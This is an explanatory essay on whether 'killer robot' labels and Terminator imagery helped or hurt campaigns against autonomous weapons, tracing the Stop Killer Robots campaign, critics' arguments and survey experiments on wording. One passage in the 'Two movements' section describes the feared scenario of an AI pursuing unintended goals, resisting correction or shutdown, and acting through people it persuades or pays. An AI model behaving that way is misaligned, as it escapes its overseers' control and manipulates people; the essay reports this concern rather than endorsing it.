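# Did killer robot imagery help or hurt campaigns on autonomous weapons and AI risk?

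## Killer robots as a phrase, a picture and a campaign

"Killer robot" is the popular name for an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) formed in 2012 to seek a ban on such weapons and put the phrase in its name. By then the press had for years illustrated the subject with science fiction, above all *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet turns on humanity and sends human-shaped machines to kill people. The press also prints these pictures beside interviews with people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, mostly against their wishes. Campaigners, critics and academics disagree about whether the phrase and the pictures have helped or hurt these causes.

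### Autonomous weapons, drones and targeting software

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains what "without human intervention" means. A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors then measure things like heat, movement, shape or radar signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person has chosen a kind of target and perhaps an area but, the ICRC stresses, does not choose or even know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike.

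A common example is the close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that a warship carries to shoot down incoming missiles. A crew member supervises it and can call off an attack. The definition does not require AI, and the ICRC counts even a landmine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. Apart from mines, militaries have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Many are fixed in place, and humans supervise almost all of them. That may change. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026).

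A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, although newspapers often confuse the two. Its pilot decides what to hit. A familiar example is the small quadcopter that both sides use in Ukraine. The pilot watches the view from the drone's camera through video goggles and steers the explosive into a vehicle or a trench. Software that helps such a drone navigate, or keeps it locked on to a target the pilot has already picked, does not make it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

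In a decision-support system, software proposes targets or actions and a human approves or rejects them. For example, a program might search surveillance video and intercepted phone data and list buildings to bomb. An officer then reviews the list before an ordinary aircraft drops ordinary bombs. The ICRC does not define these tools as autonomous weapons, but in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI it warns that the software can be unreliable and that its users can trust it too much. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared decision-support systems with autonomous weapons and found that both affect the role of humans in targeting decisions.

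The boundary between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems depends on whether a human actually decides. Campaigners therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, which means control by a person who understands the system, can intervene and can be held responsible. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour without time to check any of them is formally using decision support, but few people would call that meaningful control.

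Governments use their own wording when they discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 their expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. According to a UN transcript, the chair told delegates that the text was based on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or main function. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that if one sensor finds a target, an analytical program processes the data and another unit fires, the "system" may be the whole loose network. Its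 parts may also change from one attack to the next, so a picture of a single machine would not show the system.

### Two movements

Representatives of seven NGOs founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. Several of the founding groups had helped win the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers through *humanitarian disarmament*, the practice of campaigning to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people. At the launch, the coalition demanded a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *Our campaign and call to action*, 2013). It now calls for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" the weapons and extends its objection to policing and border control (Stop Killer Robots,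 *About Us*). It now has more than 300 member organisations working in over 75 countries.

The people who warn of *catastrophic AI risk*, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, have no such structure, with no membership list and no agreed demand. Some are academic computer scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, others work at the companies that build the most advanced AI, and others run small research institutes and charities. Their demands range from safety tests before a model's release to a halt in development. In May 2023 several hundred of them, including the heads of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The group has jointly said little beyond that. The two movements overlap. When the Geneva talks ended badly in November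 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quoted both the director of Stop Killer Robots and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a charity best known for its warnings about advanced AI.

Their central worries are nonetheless different. The campaign objects to delegating killing to machines, even if the weapon works perfectly. If a machine correctly identifies an enemy soldier and shoots him, as its designers intended, the campaign still objects because no human made the decision. Those who fear an AI catastrophe are mainly concerned with systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that might become too capable to correct or switch off. Such a system would not need to be a weapon or have a body. It could do its damage through computer networks and through the people it persuades or pays.

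The contrast is one of emphasis. In Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, a 2019 handbook updated in 2020, the roboticist Noel Sharkey also lists dangers from machines behaving unpredictably, such as rival swarms starting a war before anyone can react. And many people who worry about AI catastrophe fear that bad rulers will use obedient systems.

*The Terminator* combines the two fears, since Skynet disobeys its makers and sends machines that kill without human approval. Using a still from the film to illustrate the weapons campaign therefore adds a story about rebellion that isn't part of the campaign's case. The same image also adds metal bodies to warnings about advanced AI, although those warnings don't depend on physical robots.

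### Four kinds of imagery

Discussions of "killer robot imagery" tend to lump together four things, which different people choose for different reasons.

The label "killer robots" is the plainest of them, since it is only two words and needs no picture. Campaigners use it in headlines, as in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). News agencies attribute it to others. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, called the weapons "killer robots to their critics". The campaign's reasons for choosing the name and the objections to it are a separate dispute.

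The press also illustrates stories about autonomous weapons with film stills. *The SkyNet factor* (2014), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter for Good Authority, collects examples from coverage of the first UN expert meeting on the subject, in May 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* announced "Judgment Day" at the UN over a still from *RoboCop*, Reuters used *The Terminator*, and a few outlets used Cylons, the robots of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. News editors normally choose such pictures and headlines, and writers who had submitted sober opinion pieces told Carpenter they were surprised and dismayed. Intagliata's *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, a short podcast for *Scientific American*, opens with the *Terminator* line "I'll be back" and cuts straight to the AI professor Toby Walsh saying "We are not talking about Terminator." The press still uses killer robot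 imagery, though a generic robot may now replace the film character. Travers's *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026), a preview of the November 2026 talks for the international justice news site JusticeInfo, appeared with a stock picture whose file name begins "killer-robots-army".

Advocates have also made films. The best known is *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short drama about swarms of palm-sized drones that hunt down individual people. Advocates control the script of such a film and can keep it close to technology they consider feasible. Like the Terminator stills, though, *Slaughterbots* is an *embodied threat image*, meaning a picture or story that shows the danger of AI as a physical machine attacking people.

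Campaigners' own logos and mascots mostly look unlike Hollywood's killer robots. The campaign's early logo combined gears with a crosshairs, and its mascot was a talking robot named David Wreckham. *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013), by Article 36, the NGO that organised the launch, describes him handing out bumper stickers to passers-by in Parliament Square. Carpenter reports in Good Authority that the campaigners chose this branding to weaken the link with Hollywood in people's minds. It is not clear that this worked. Fortune's sympathetic account of that week, *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (2013), begins by remarking that the scene outside Parliament had "all the trappings of a sci-fi film". Campaigners have also sometimes used frightening pictures. The Human Rights Watch article includes a drawing of a person shielding their face from oncoming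 autonomous weapons.

A finding about the phrase, the pictures or the campaign may not hold for the other two. If a researcher asks half of a sample about "killer robots" and the other half about "autonomous weapons" and gets the same answers, the label didn't affect those answers. But that result doesn't show how a photograph of a metal skull affects someone scrolling past it, or how a seven-minute drama affects a diplomat. The campaign was also responsible for its name, but it could not have stopped editors from using *The Terminator*. Carpenter says they were doing so as early as 2007, before the campaign existed.

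### Helped or hurt, compared with what?

Killer robot imagery can help or hurt a campaign on at least four outcomes: the attention an issue gets, what the public thinks about it, which organisations and experts join the coalition, and what governments do. It can improve one while worsening another. In the media chapter of the Stop Killer Robots handbook, Clare Conboy, the campaign's communications manager, cautions that "scandal or impending doom" may intrigue an audience but will not inspire it to act. This distinction between attention and action is her working judgement, and the handbook gives no data to support it.

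Scholars have terms for two possible effects of a frightening picture. *Securitization* means presenting an issue as a grave threat that justifies exceptional measures, which could help a campaign for a pre-emptive ban. *Science-fictionalization* means treating an issue as fantasy, so that taking it seriously looks foolish. The same image might convince a newspaper reader that the threat is grave but lead an arms control official to dismiss it as fantasy.

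Showing that the imagery caused any of this requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. For attention, the right comparison is with the coverage that the same coalition would have got under a duller name, which nobody can observe directly. Counting the articles that appeared after April 2013 does not show how much the name contributed, because the press had been covering military robots in the language of science fiction for six years before the launch.

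Public opinion is easier to study, though ordinary polls do not settle the matter. The polling company Ipsos found 56% of respondents opposed to autonomous weapons in January 2017 and 61% in December 2018, which the campaign presented as growing opposition. The first poll covered 23 countries and the second 26, which makes the trend less clear. The bigger problem is that we cannot tell from a rise over two years whether it came from a name, a film or something else in the news. A *survey experiment*, which randomly gives respondents different wordings or materials and compares their answers, can isolate the effect of a name or film, at least at the moment they answer. Its weakness is that respondents have already spent their lives in a world where *The Terminator* exists.

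The killer robots campaign grew from seven founding NGOs to more than 300 members, so its name did not prevent growth. But there is no record of the engineers, officers or officials who might have joined a campaign with a more sober name, or of the people who would never have heard of such a campaign. Those groups matter most in comparing the two approaches.

The imagery's effect on policy is the hardest to judge, because so much else shapes policy. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on the text describing the weapons. In November a review conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold reported. Under a consensus rule a single government can block negotiations, and Russia would probably not have given way to a campaign with different imagery. So the two outcomes are equally weak evidence about whether the imagery hurt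 or helped. Earlier weapons bans, which campaigners won without science fiction, are a better comparison, though landmines had already maimed thousands of people by the time governments banned them.

Killer robot imagery may also lead people to neglect problems it doesn't show. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that dramatic warnings about AI reduce concern for, or action on, its less dramatic harms.

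## What campaigners and critics said about the label

Most of the evidence about why campaigners called autonomous weapons "killer robots", and how the name affected their work, comes from Charli Carpenter. Scholars of international relations had long claimed that popular culture affects policy, but few had observed this directly. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016) draws on in-depth interviews with leading advocates and her own observation of key campaign events. Her shorter pieces from 2013 and 2014 describe how the association with Hollywood films first kept disarmament groups away from the subject, and how campaigners later had to work around it while critics used it against them.

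Interviews and observation are better for learning what campaigners intended than what the name achieved, since advocates have a stake in the answer. Carpenter also took a side in 2013, while her research was under way, when she wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the charge of sensationalism was among the "more specious" criticisms of the campaign. To her credit, she had tested that charge with a survey that could have embarrassed the campaigners.

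### Why disarmament groups stayed away

The roboticist Noel Sharkey began calling for international rules on robotic weapons in 2007. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and asked the established disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused. Carpenter writes in Good Authority that the hype around such weapons was the reason. Campaigners worried that the public would hear "science fiction", or that critics would accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. The earliest NGO statement on the weapons, which she quotes, reflects this worry. It says that although some readers may dismiss military robots as science fiction, the real thing is getting closer.

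If Carpenter is right, the imagery delayed the campaign. The fear of being associated with science fiction was probably real, but it may not have caused the delay. In *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) studied six disarmament campaigns through interviews, the links between organisations' websites and the careers of their staff. They cite Carpenter's own earlier finding that in 2009 disarmament groups were also paying no attention to the bombing and shelling of towns, which has no association with science fiction. Richard Moyes, a campaigner at Action on Armed Violence, tried to interest his organisation in autonomous weapons in 2008 and in explosive weapons from 2009, and found little support for either.

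Until the treaty banning cluster munitions came into force in August 2010, many of these people were also busy pressing governments to ratify it. They might well have left autonomous weapons alone in those years even if *The Terminator* had never existed.

### *Losing Humanity* and the choice of name

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the killer robots campaign for Human Rights Watch, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the weapons first appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011. Staff then passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". On 5 March 2012 Article 36 became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban, and Human Rights Watch began work on the subject soon afterwards. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the resulting report, *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*.

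*Losing Humanity* contains fifty pages of legal and ethical argument. According to *Losing Humanity report*, a Stop Killer Robots web page about the document, it warned that autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians. It also warned that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the deaths, which would weaken the law as a deterrent. It called for a pre-emptive ban.

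Wareham credits the phrase "killer robots" to Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines and commented on drafts of the report. Killer robots had been stock figures of fiction for decades, so Williams can't literally have "coined" the phrase, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write, but she may well have been the person who attached it to a weapons ban.

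Carpenter reported in the comments on her Duck of Minerva post that campaigners had told her the label was mainly a way to engage the media. In Good Authority, she quotes a more defensive reason from Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament. He compared the choice to Tyrion Lannister's lesson in *Game of Thrones* that if someone calls you a name, you should make it your armour. He argued that everyone was going to think of science fiction anyway, so campaigners did better to mention it at once and then move on to real weapons. Rose Eveleth, a journalist writing in *The Atlantic*, thought picking the name was the smartest thing the movement had done.

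The name coincided with a burst of press interest. By August 2013, Carpenter was writing on Duck of Minerva about a "media frenzy" over killer robots. Coverage invoked films from the start. Smith (2012) opened *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, published the day *Losing Humanity* came out, with "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people without permission" and presented this as the campaigners' warning. The accompanying photograph showed an X-47B, an experimental pilotless American naval aircraft.

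It is hard to say how much of this interest was due to the name. A report about robot soldiers might have made the news under any title, and Human Rights Watch was already well known. In a 2014 book, Carpenter herself attributed the issue's rise largely to the backing of powerful organisations, including Human Rights Watch.

Other news helped too, by giving journalists more reason to write about armed robots. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen were a running controversy in 2012 and 2013, and the choice of an X-47B to illustrate Smith's story suggests how easily that subject merged with autonomous weapons. On 21 November, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Officials must have been drafting it well before the report appeared. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of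 the Non-combatant*, described the directive as close to a moratorium on certain classes of lethal robots.

Carpenter's statements about the label's effect on the media are somewhat inconsistent. In 2013 she wrote that the label seemed to have worked on the media. A year later, in Good Authority, she called it a "myth" that the issue got media attention because of the campaign's name, since reporters had already been writing about Terminators for years. Both can be true if the name mostly helped campaigners get into existing coverage. Journalists who wanted to write about killer robots now had a report to cite and an organisation to call for a quotation.

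### How campaigners handled the film images

Campaigners adopted the "killer robots" label but tried to distance it from the Terminator films. Wareham told Carpenter, in remarks quoted in Good Authority, that their first press release had said they were "not talking about the Terminator" and that they kept repeating it. She took the "silly headlines" as a sign that the media did not yet treat the issue maturely.

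The logo and David Wreckham, the robot mascot, served the same purpose. Human Rights Watch (2013) called him a "friendly robot" in a photo caption. Wareham said the campaign used humour to show that it loved robots and objected only to arming them. The robot stunts continued well after the launch. A media advisory reprinted in the Stop Killer Robots handbook invites photographers to see a robot with campaigners at the Brandenburg Gate in March 2019.

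The campaign also used different words for different audiences. Its press releases said "killer robots" because ordinary people would understand the term. In reports and in remarks to governments and military lawyers, campaigners spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", proportionality and human control. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) records that the campaign sent 40 people to the first Geneva meeting on the weapons in May 2014, where they held daily side events and addressed the delegates directly. Carpenter writes in Good Authority that none of them mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator from the floor, and that campaigners saw themselves as "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue. In practice, campaigners sometimes mixed the two vocabularies. In a rebuttal to critics, Human Rights Watch (2014) lists both a "Q&A on Fully Autonomous Weapons" and a report on "the Human Rights Implications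 of Killer Robots" among its recent publications.

Carpenter is a little generous in saying that the campaign generally avoided science fiction metaphors, apart from its name. In an official October release, Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted its arms director, Steve Goose, warning that killer robots might go "from a science fiction nightmare to a deadly reality". The bibliography of Carpenter's 2016 article lists two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* was in cinemas. One, on the campaign's website, is titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and the other "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Campaigners were willing to use a new film to get noticed, and they liked the line that fiction was coming true, though they did not base their legal case on films.

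### The charge of scare tactics

The best-documented dispute about the label began with an emailed request for Human Rights Watch's supporters to sign a petition to President Obama. According to the email, a killer robot might not realise that a child running into the street with a toy gun was harmless, and might not understand a mother's plea for the child's life. In February 2013, two months before the London launch, Benjamin Wittes reprinted the email in *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots* (Wittes, 2013) on Lawfare, the national security law website he edited. He had been having a careful exchange about autonomous weapons with Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, and he asked Malinowski whether this was the serious conversation he had meant to start.

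Malinowski conceded that the email was "clearly over-simplified" and that the world was far from having killer robots that met mothers and children on a battlefield. But he argued that large organisations have to simplify when they recruit supporters. He said he had signed petitions made of slogans and exclamation marks, but never one that read like his own posts on Lawfare. In his view, a slogan shows policymakers that a certain outcome would horrify the public, and the detailed discussion can follow.

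Greg McNeal of *Forbes* focused on the word "horrified". *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"* (Wittes, 2013) quotes his reply at length. McNeal argued that making policymakers expect public horror is what a fear campaign does. He also rejected the suggestion that only fundraisers wrote this way, noting that Human Rights Watch's own experts used the same phrases in a video called "Pull the Plug on Killer Robots" and that Goose had repeatedly used "killer robots" in an article under his own name. McNeal concluded that the "fear meme" was central to the organisation's advocacy, including its expert commentary.

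McNeal was right that the experts used the phrase throughout their work, and his examples count against the idea that campaigners used it only in headlines. But the examples don't show that the phrase distorted the experts' claims. Replacing "killer robots" with "fully autonomous weapons" in the sentences he quotes from Goose turns most of them into ordinary legal arguments, such as the claim that the weapons could not distinguish adequately between combatants and civilians.

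The email implied that the machine in the street was nearly ready, which was a worse fault than its vocabulary. It said that researchers were laying the groundwork "at this very moment" and urged readers to stop "this program before it is finished". McNeal also assumed that the phrase frightened people. Carpenter responded in Duck of Minerva later that year with a survey of Americans in which the wording made almost no difference.

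Arkin's objection was more serious, because he thought the fear might lead to civilian deaths. In his essay, he argued that human soldiers commit atrocities out of anger, revenge and panic, while a robot need not protect itself and so could hold fire when unsure of a target. It could also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and report crimes by the soldiers around it. If such machines eventually obeyed the laws of war better than people do, he argued, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He therefore considered a ban premature and urged readers not to give in to fears that come from Hollywood and science fiction.

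At the time of the launch, he told the BBC that a moratorium made more sense than "simply crying out, 'ban the killer robots'" (Georgia Tech, 2013). In Geneva the following year, he criticised the coalition for basing its position on "pathos" and "hype", according to Good Authority.

This is a serious argument against a ban, but it has little to do with the name. Campaigners and Arkin disagreed about whether a machine could ever exercise the judgement that the laws of war require, and a duller name would not have changed that. Arkin's restrained, law-abiding robots were as hypothetical as the ones in the petition. He wrote that they would come "not soon and not easily", and that he was not averse to an outright ban. In the short term, his moratorium and the campaign's ban would both have kept the weapons off the battlefield.

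Carpenter also reports that, at the same Geneva meeting, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and said that he would take an "objective" view instead of "demonizing" the weapons. She took this as a dig at the NGOs. By her account in Good Authority, the people who brought up science fiction at the meeting were supporters of autonomous weapons who wanted to dismiss the coalition's arguments as hype. Carpenter is the only source for Melzer's words and for Arkin's "pathos" and "hype". If her account is right, the films had become a convenient way to attack the campaign, even at a meeting where the campaigners avoided mentioning them.

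The writer Joshua Foust made the cultural argument more directly. In a passage that Carpenter quotes on Duck of Minerva, he suggested that people worry about autonomous weapons partly because American films have taught them that independent machines cause humanity's downfall. Carpenter replied with a list of armed robots that audiences love, including R2-D2, Commander Data of *Star Trek* and the reprogrammed Terminator who protects a boy in the second film. Her readers were only partly persuaded, and one pointed out that several of these characters are good mainly because they fight bad robots. The list shows that science fiction portrays armed machines in different ways, but her examples include no press article about the Geneva talks illustrated with R2-D2.

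Another of Carpenter's readers made the opposite objection to McNeal's. Commenting on her Duck of Minerva post about the survey, this reader wrote that "killer robots" sounds like a comic book, which lets opponents belittle a serious subject. Carpenter replied that she had designed the survey with both possibilities in mind and had found little effect in either direction. Her reply is fair as far as the public is concerned, but the reader was worried about "those with an interest" in belittling the issue, and a sample of ordinary Americans is weak evidence of how a defence official might use the phrase in an argument.

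The word "killer" also suggests someone who means to kill, which conflicts with the campaign's own legal argument. In the Stop Killer Robots handbook, two lawyers from the Harvard clinic explain that a robot cannot commit a crime because it has no mental state, which is why they fear that nobody would be held accountable for the deaths. Wareham reports that Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, warned delegates in Geneva not to anthropomorphise machines, because machines respond to inputs and do not make decisions. The American delegation made a similar point, saying that people set the criteria and the weapon matches what it detects against them. Neither remark was aimed specifically at the campaign's name, but both apply to it.

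### Who deserves credit for the campaign's rise

Campaigners described their progress in glowing terms. In August 2014 Human Rights Watch (2014) wrote that in less than two years autonomous weapons had "vaulted to the top" of the global disarmament and human rights agenda. Wareham notes that 44 governments spoke publicly about the weapons for the first time in 2013, and that the CCW took up the subject almost exactly a year after *Losing Humanity* was published. These dates and numbers are solid, but the people reporting them had chosen the name, written the report and run the campaign, and NGOs need donors and members to believe their work succeeds.

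Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give the name no role in their explanation of the campaign's origins. In their account, a small group of professional campaigners takes its contacts and methods from one weapons ban to the next. Seven of the eight organisations on the steering committee in April 2013 had worked closely on the landmines campaign or had leaders who had. Goose, who edited *Losing Humanity*, is married to Williams, and Wareham had assisted Williams on landmines. The two scholars argue that once Article 36 had called for a ban, Human Rights Watch had to move fast to shape the issue. Both organisations preferred a ban to the regulation that ICRAC had suggested, because they knew how to campaign for bans.

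The order of events supports part of this. The campaign dates its founding meeting to 19 October 2012, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date it to 17 November. Either way, the founders agreed to work together before *Losing Humanity* was published, so the attention it drew cannot have been their reason.

Other parts of the theory fit less well. The two scholars infer from the timing that Human Rights Watch acted from fear of losing control of the issue, but nobody they quote says so. They also expect new campaigns to begin when old ones free up their staff, yet this one began while campaigns on explosive weapons and nuclear weapons were still running. And they write that the weapons are too complex for "a simple, catchy message", which seems inconsistent with the coalition's name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

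Professional networks explain well who founded the campaign and why it demanded a ban, but not why newspapers covered it. The name "killer robots" is still plausibly part of the reason for that coverage. The two explanations would conflict only if press coverage had brought in the NGOs, and it did not bring in the founders.

The interviews in the same study also suggest that press attention did not turn into resources. In May 2017 Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that funding had "just been dropping off". Laura Boillot of Article 36, the first NGO to call for a ban, named explosive weapons and a nuclear ban as her organisation's main concerns. The two scholars also searched the website of the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, another member of the steering committee, and found 28 mentions of "killer robots" and 228 of "nuclear ban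 negotiations". Governments were in the middle of negotiating the nuclear treaty that month, which must have inflated the second number. Even so, some of the campaign's closest partners were putting their main effort into other issues.

### From killer robots to "digital dehumanisation"

The campaign's description of the problem has changed more than its name. In 2012 and 2013 the campaign stressed that the weapons would break the laws of war and kill civilians, as earlier campaigns had said of landmines and cluster bombs. But Boillot told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that those earlier campaigns had relied on the testimony of victims, and that killer robots had no victims yet.

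Human control soon became as prominent as harm to civilians, partly because a government could endorse it without endorsing a ban. According to Wareham's record of the May 2014 meeting, only five governments called for a ban (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan). Many more, including Britain, France and Germany, stressed that people must keep meaningful control over targeting and attack. By 2020 Wareham was writing in the Stop Killer Robots handbook that retaining human control was the "positive way of framing" the campaign's goal, although she insisted that the goal itself, a pre-emptive ban, had not changed since the beginning.

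The campaign also widens its case in the handbook, with chapters on gender and bias and on racism. In the legal chapter, it objects that machines would choose whom to kill by algorithm, with no regard for the worth of the person. In the media chapter, it advises campaigners to remember what their audience already believes about the subject, which is sensible because they have to use the term "killer robots" to introduce themselves.

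Stop Killer Robots now uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for a process that reduces people to data and then uses the data to make decisions that harm them. The extreme case is a weapon that kills someone because a heat signature matches a profile, but the same objection covers the campaign's newer concern with policing and borders. The term also suits the broader treaty the campaign now seeks, which its website calls "new international law on autonomy in weapons systems".

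There is no good evidence that this was a retreat from a name that had become embarrassing. The coalition has dropped "Campaign to" from its name but kept "Stop Killer Robots". Wareham's "positive way of framing" was an addition to the old demand, and the wider case may owe more to new people and new member organisations. Human Rights Watch no longer coordinates the campaign, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's theory suggests that different staff would bring a different emphasis.

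## Survey experiments on the label and on science fiction

Both sides in the dispute over the name "killer robots" thought they knew how the public would react to it. Others suspect that films shaped public opinion long before the campaign existed. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre asking, about a world without the *Terminator* films, "would we fear autonomous lethal machines?"

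We can't observe what would have happened without the films, but since 2013 a few researchers have changed a survey's wording, reminded some people of films and not others, or asked who watches science fiction.

### Carpenter's 2013 survey

Carpenter ran her experiment in May 2013, a few weeks after the campaign's London launch, by adding questions to a national online survey by the polling company YouGov. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that 55% of the 1,000 Americans surveyed opposed the weapons, including 39% who were strongly opposed. Of the rest, 26% were at least somewhat in favour and 18% were not sure. The survey also found that 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

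The survey tested whether wording changed people's answers. In the opening question, 500 people read about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other 500 read about "lethal robots". In the next question, about the campaign, half of the sample read its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the other half read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". Neither change made much difference to the answers. In *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), a press release from her university, Carpenter concluded that people fear removing humans from the loop and are "not simply scared of the label".

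The phrase "killer robots" therefore appeared only in the question about the campaign. The survey tested whether the name increased support for a ban, and whether the word "robots" made the weapons less popular. It did not directly test whether "killer robots" makes the weapons less popular, though it would be odd if "killer" had a large effect on the weapons' popularity and none on support for a ban.

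Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Opponents worried that the machines would malfunction, had no conscience and could not tell civilians from soldiers, and that dictators would use them. One person who was "not sure" wrote that the idea sounded like "the terminator in real life", so at least one respondent thought of the film without a campaigner bringing it up. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. A later analysis of such answers in Good Authority found that few supporters mentioned foreign civilians, so the public had apparently not heard Arkin's argument that robots might commit fewer atrocities than soldiers.

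The press release also emphasized a figure of 73% opposition among active-duty military personnel. That figure deserves little weight because active-duty troops make up well under 1% of American adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include fewer than ten.

Polls with neutral wording support Carpenter's main conclusion. The 2018 poll in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* described the weapons and explained how they differ from drones, without calling them killer robots in the question. Even without that term, 52% of respondents in the United States were opposed and 24% in favour, close to what Carpenter had found five years earlier.

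### Horowitz and the argument over context

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that people answered Carpenter's question as they did partly because they had so little information. He asked a version of it in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Without any context, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons and 38% supported them, a result similar to Carpenter's. Support was higher among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops or would be more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that public opposition was "contextual".

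This mattered because of the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899. Where no treaty covers a weapon, the clause refers governments to "the dictates of the public conscience". *Losing Humanity* had invoked it against autonomous weapons, and Carpenter's survey seemed to show that the public conscience was against them. Horowitz thought it was too early to draw that conclusion if a sentence or two about military benefits could change the answers.

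Carpenter objected that he had asked leading questions. His scenarios described possible advantages of the weapons but no robots that ran amok or killed civilians. She compared this to asking about torture after describing a ticking bomb and assuming that torture works. In her view, researchers who want to learn the public conscience should ask a plain question and then let people give their reasons.

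Horowitz replied that he had wanted to know how public opinion would respond to the arguments politicians and generals would probably make, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He said that some respondents had in fact read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had left out a scenario with worse weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons without one. He added that a plain question cannot separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons, and may lead people who have never thought about the subject to make up an opinion on the spot.

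Carpenter answered in the comments that he had asked people "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer".

She was right that Horowitz's experiment was one-sided. It shows that favourable information raises support, but not how far unfavourable information would lower it. But her own method relies on people knowing why they hold their views. Horowitz doubted that they do, since moral reactions are often unconscious, and the same doubt applies to science fiction. Someone whom *The Terminator* had made uneasy about armed machines might well write "it could malfunction" and never think of the film.

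Recent polling fits Horowitz's view that opinion depends on the situation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, almost exactly the split Horowitz had found nine years earlier. The match may be partly coincidence, because "AI-enabled weapons" is a broader category than autonomous weapons. Opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was already building such weapons.

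Horowitz's respondents changed their answers when they read something relevant to the decision. This matters for the dispute about imagery because if Americans had firm views on autonomous weapons, no wording could have shifted them, and Carpenter's result would be weak evidence about the label in particular.

### Films as "synthetic experiences"

Carpenter's survey compared names, but science fiction films might matter more than the name. Few people have direct experience of war or diplomacy, and almost nobody has encountered an autonomous weapon. The political scientists Daniel and Musgrave argue that fiction supplies "synthetic experiences" instead. Someone who has watched a dozen films in which armed machines go wrong may draw on them when a pollster asks about real ones.

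The theory suggests that people who have seen many such films should hold different views from people who have seen few. It also suggests that a reminder of the films should affect heavy viewers most, because they have more to remember. The phrase "killer robots" might itself act as a reminder.

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested these ideas in a 2018 article for *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and television series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they already had science fiction in mind, and the other half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the survey used the term "killer robots" for the weapons.

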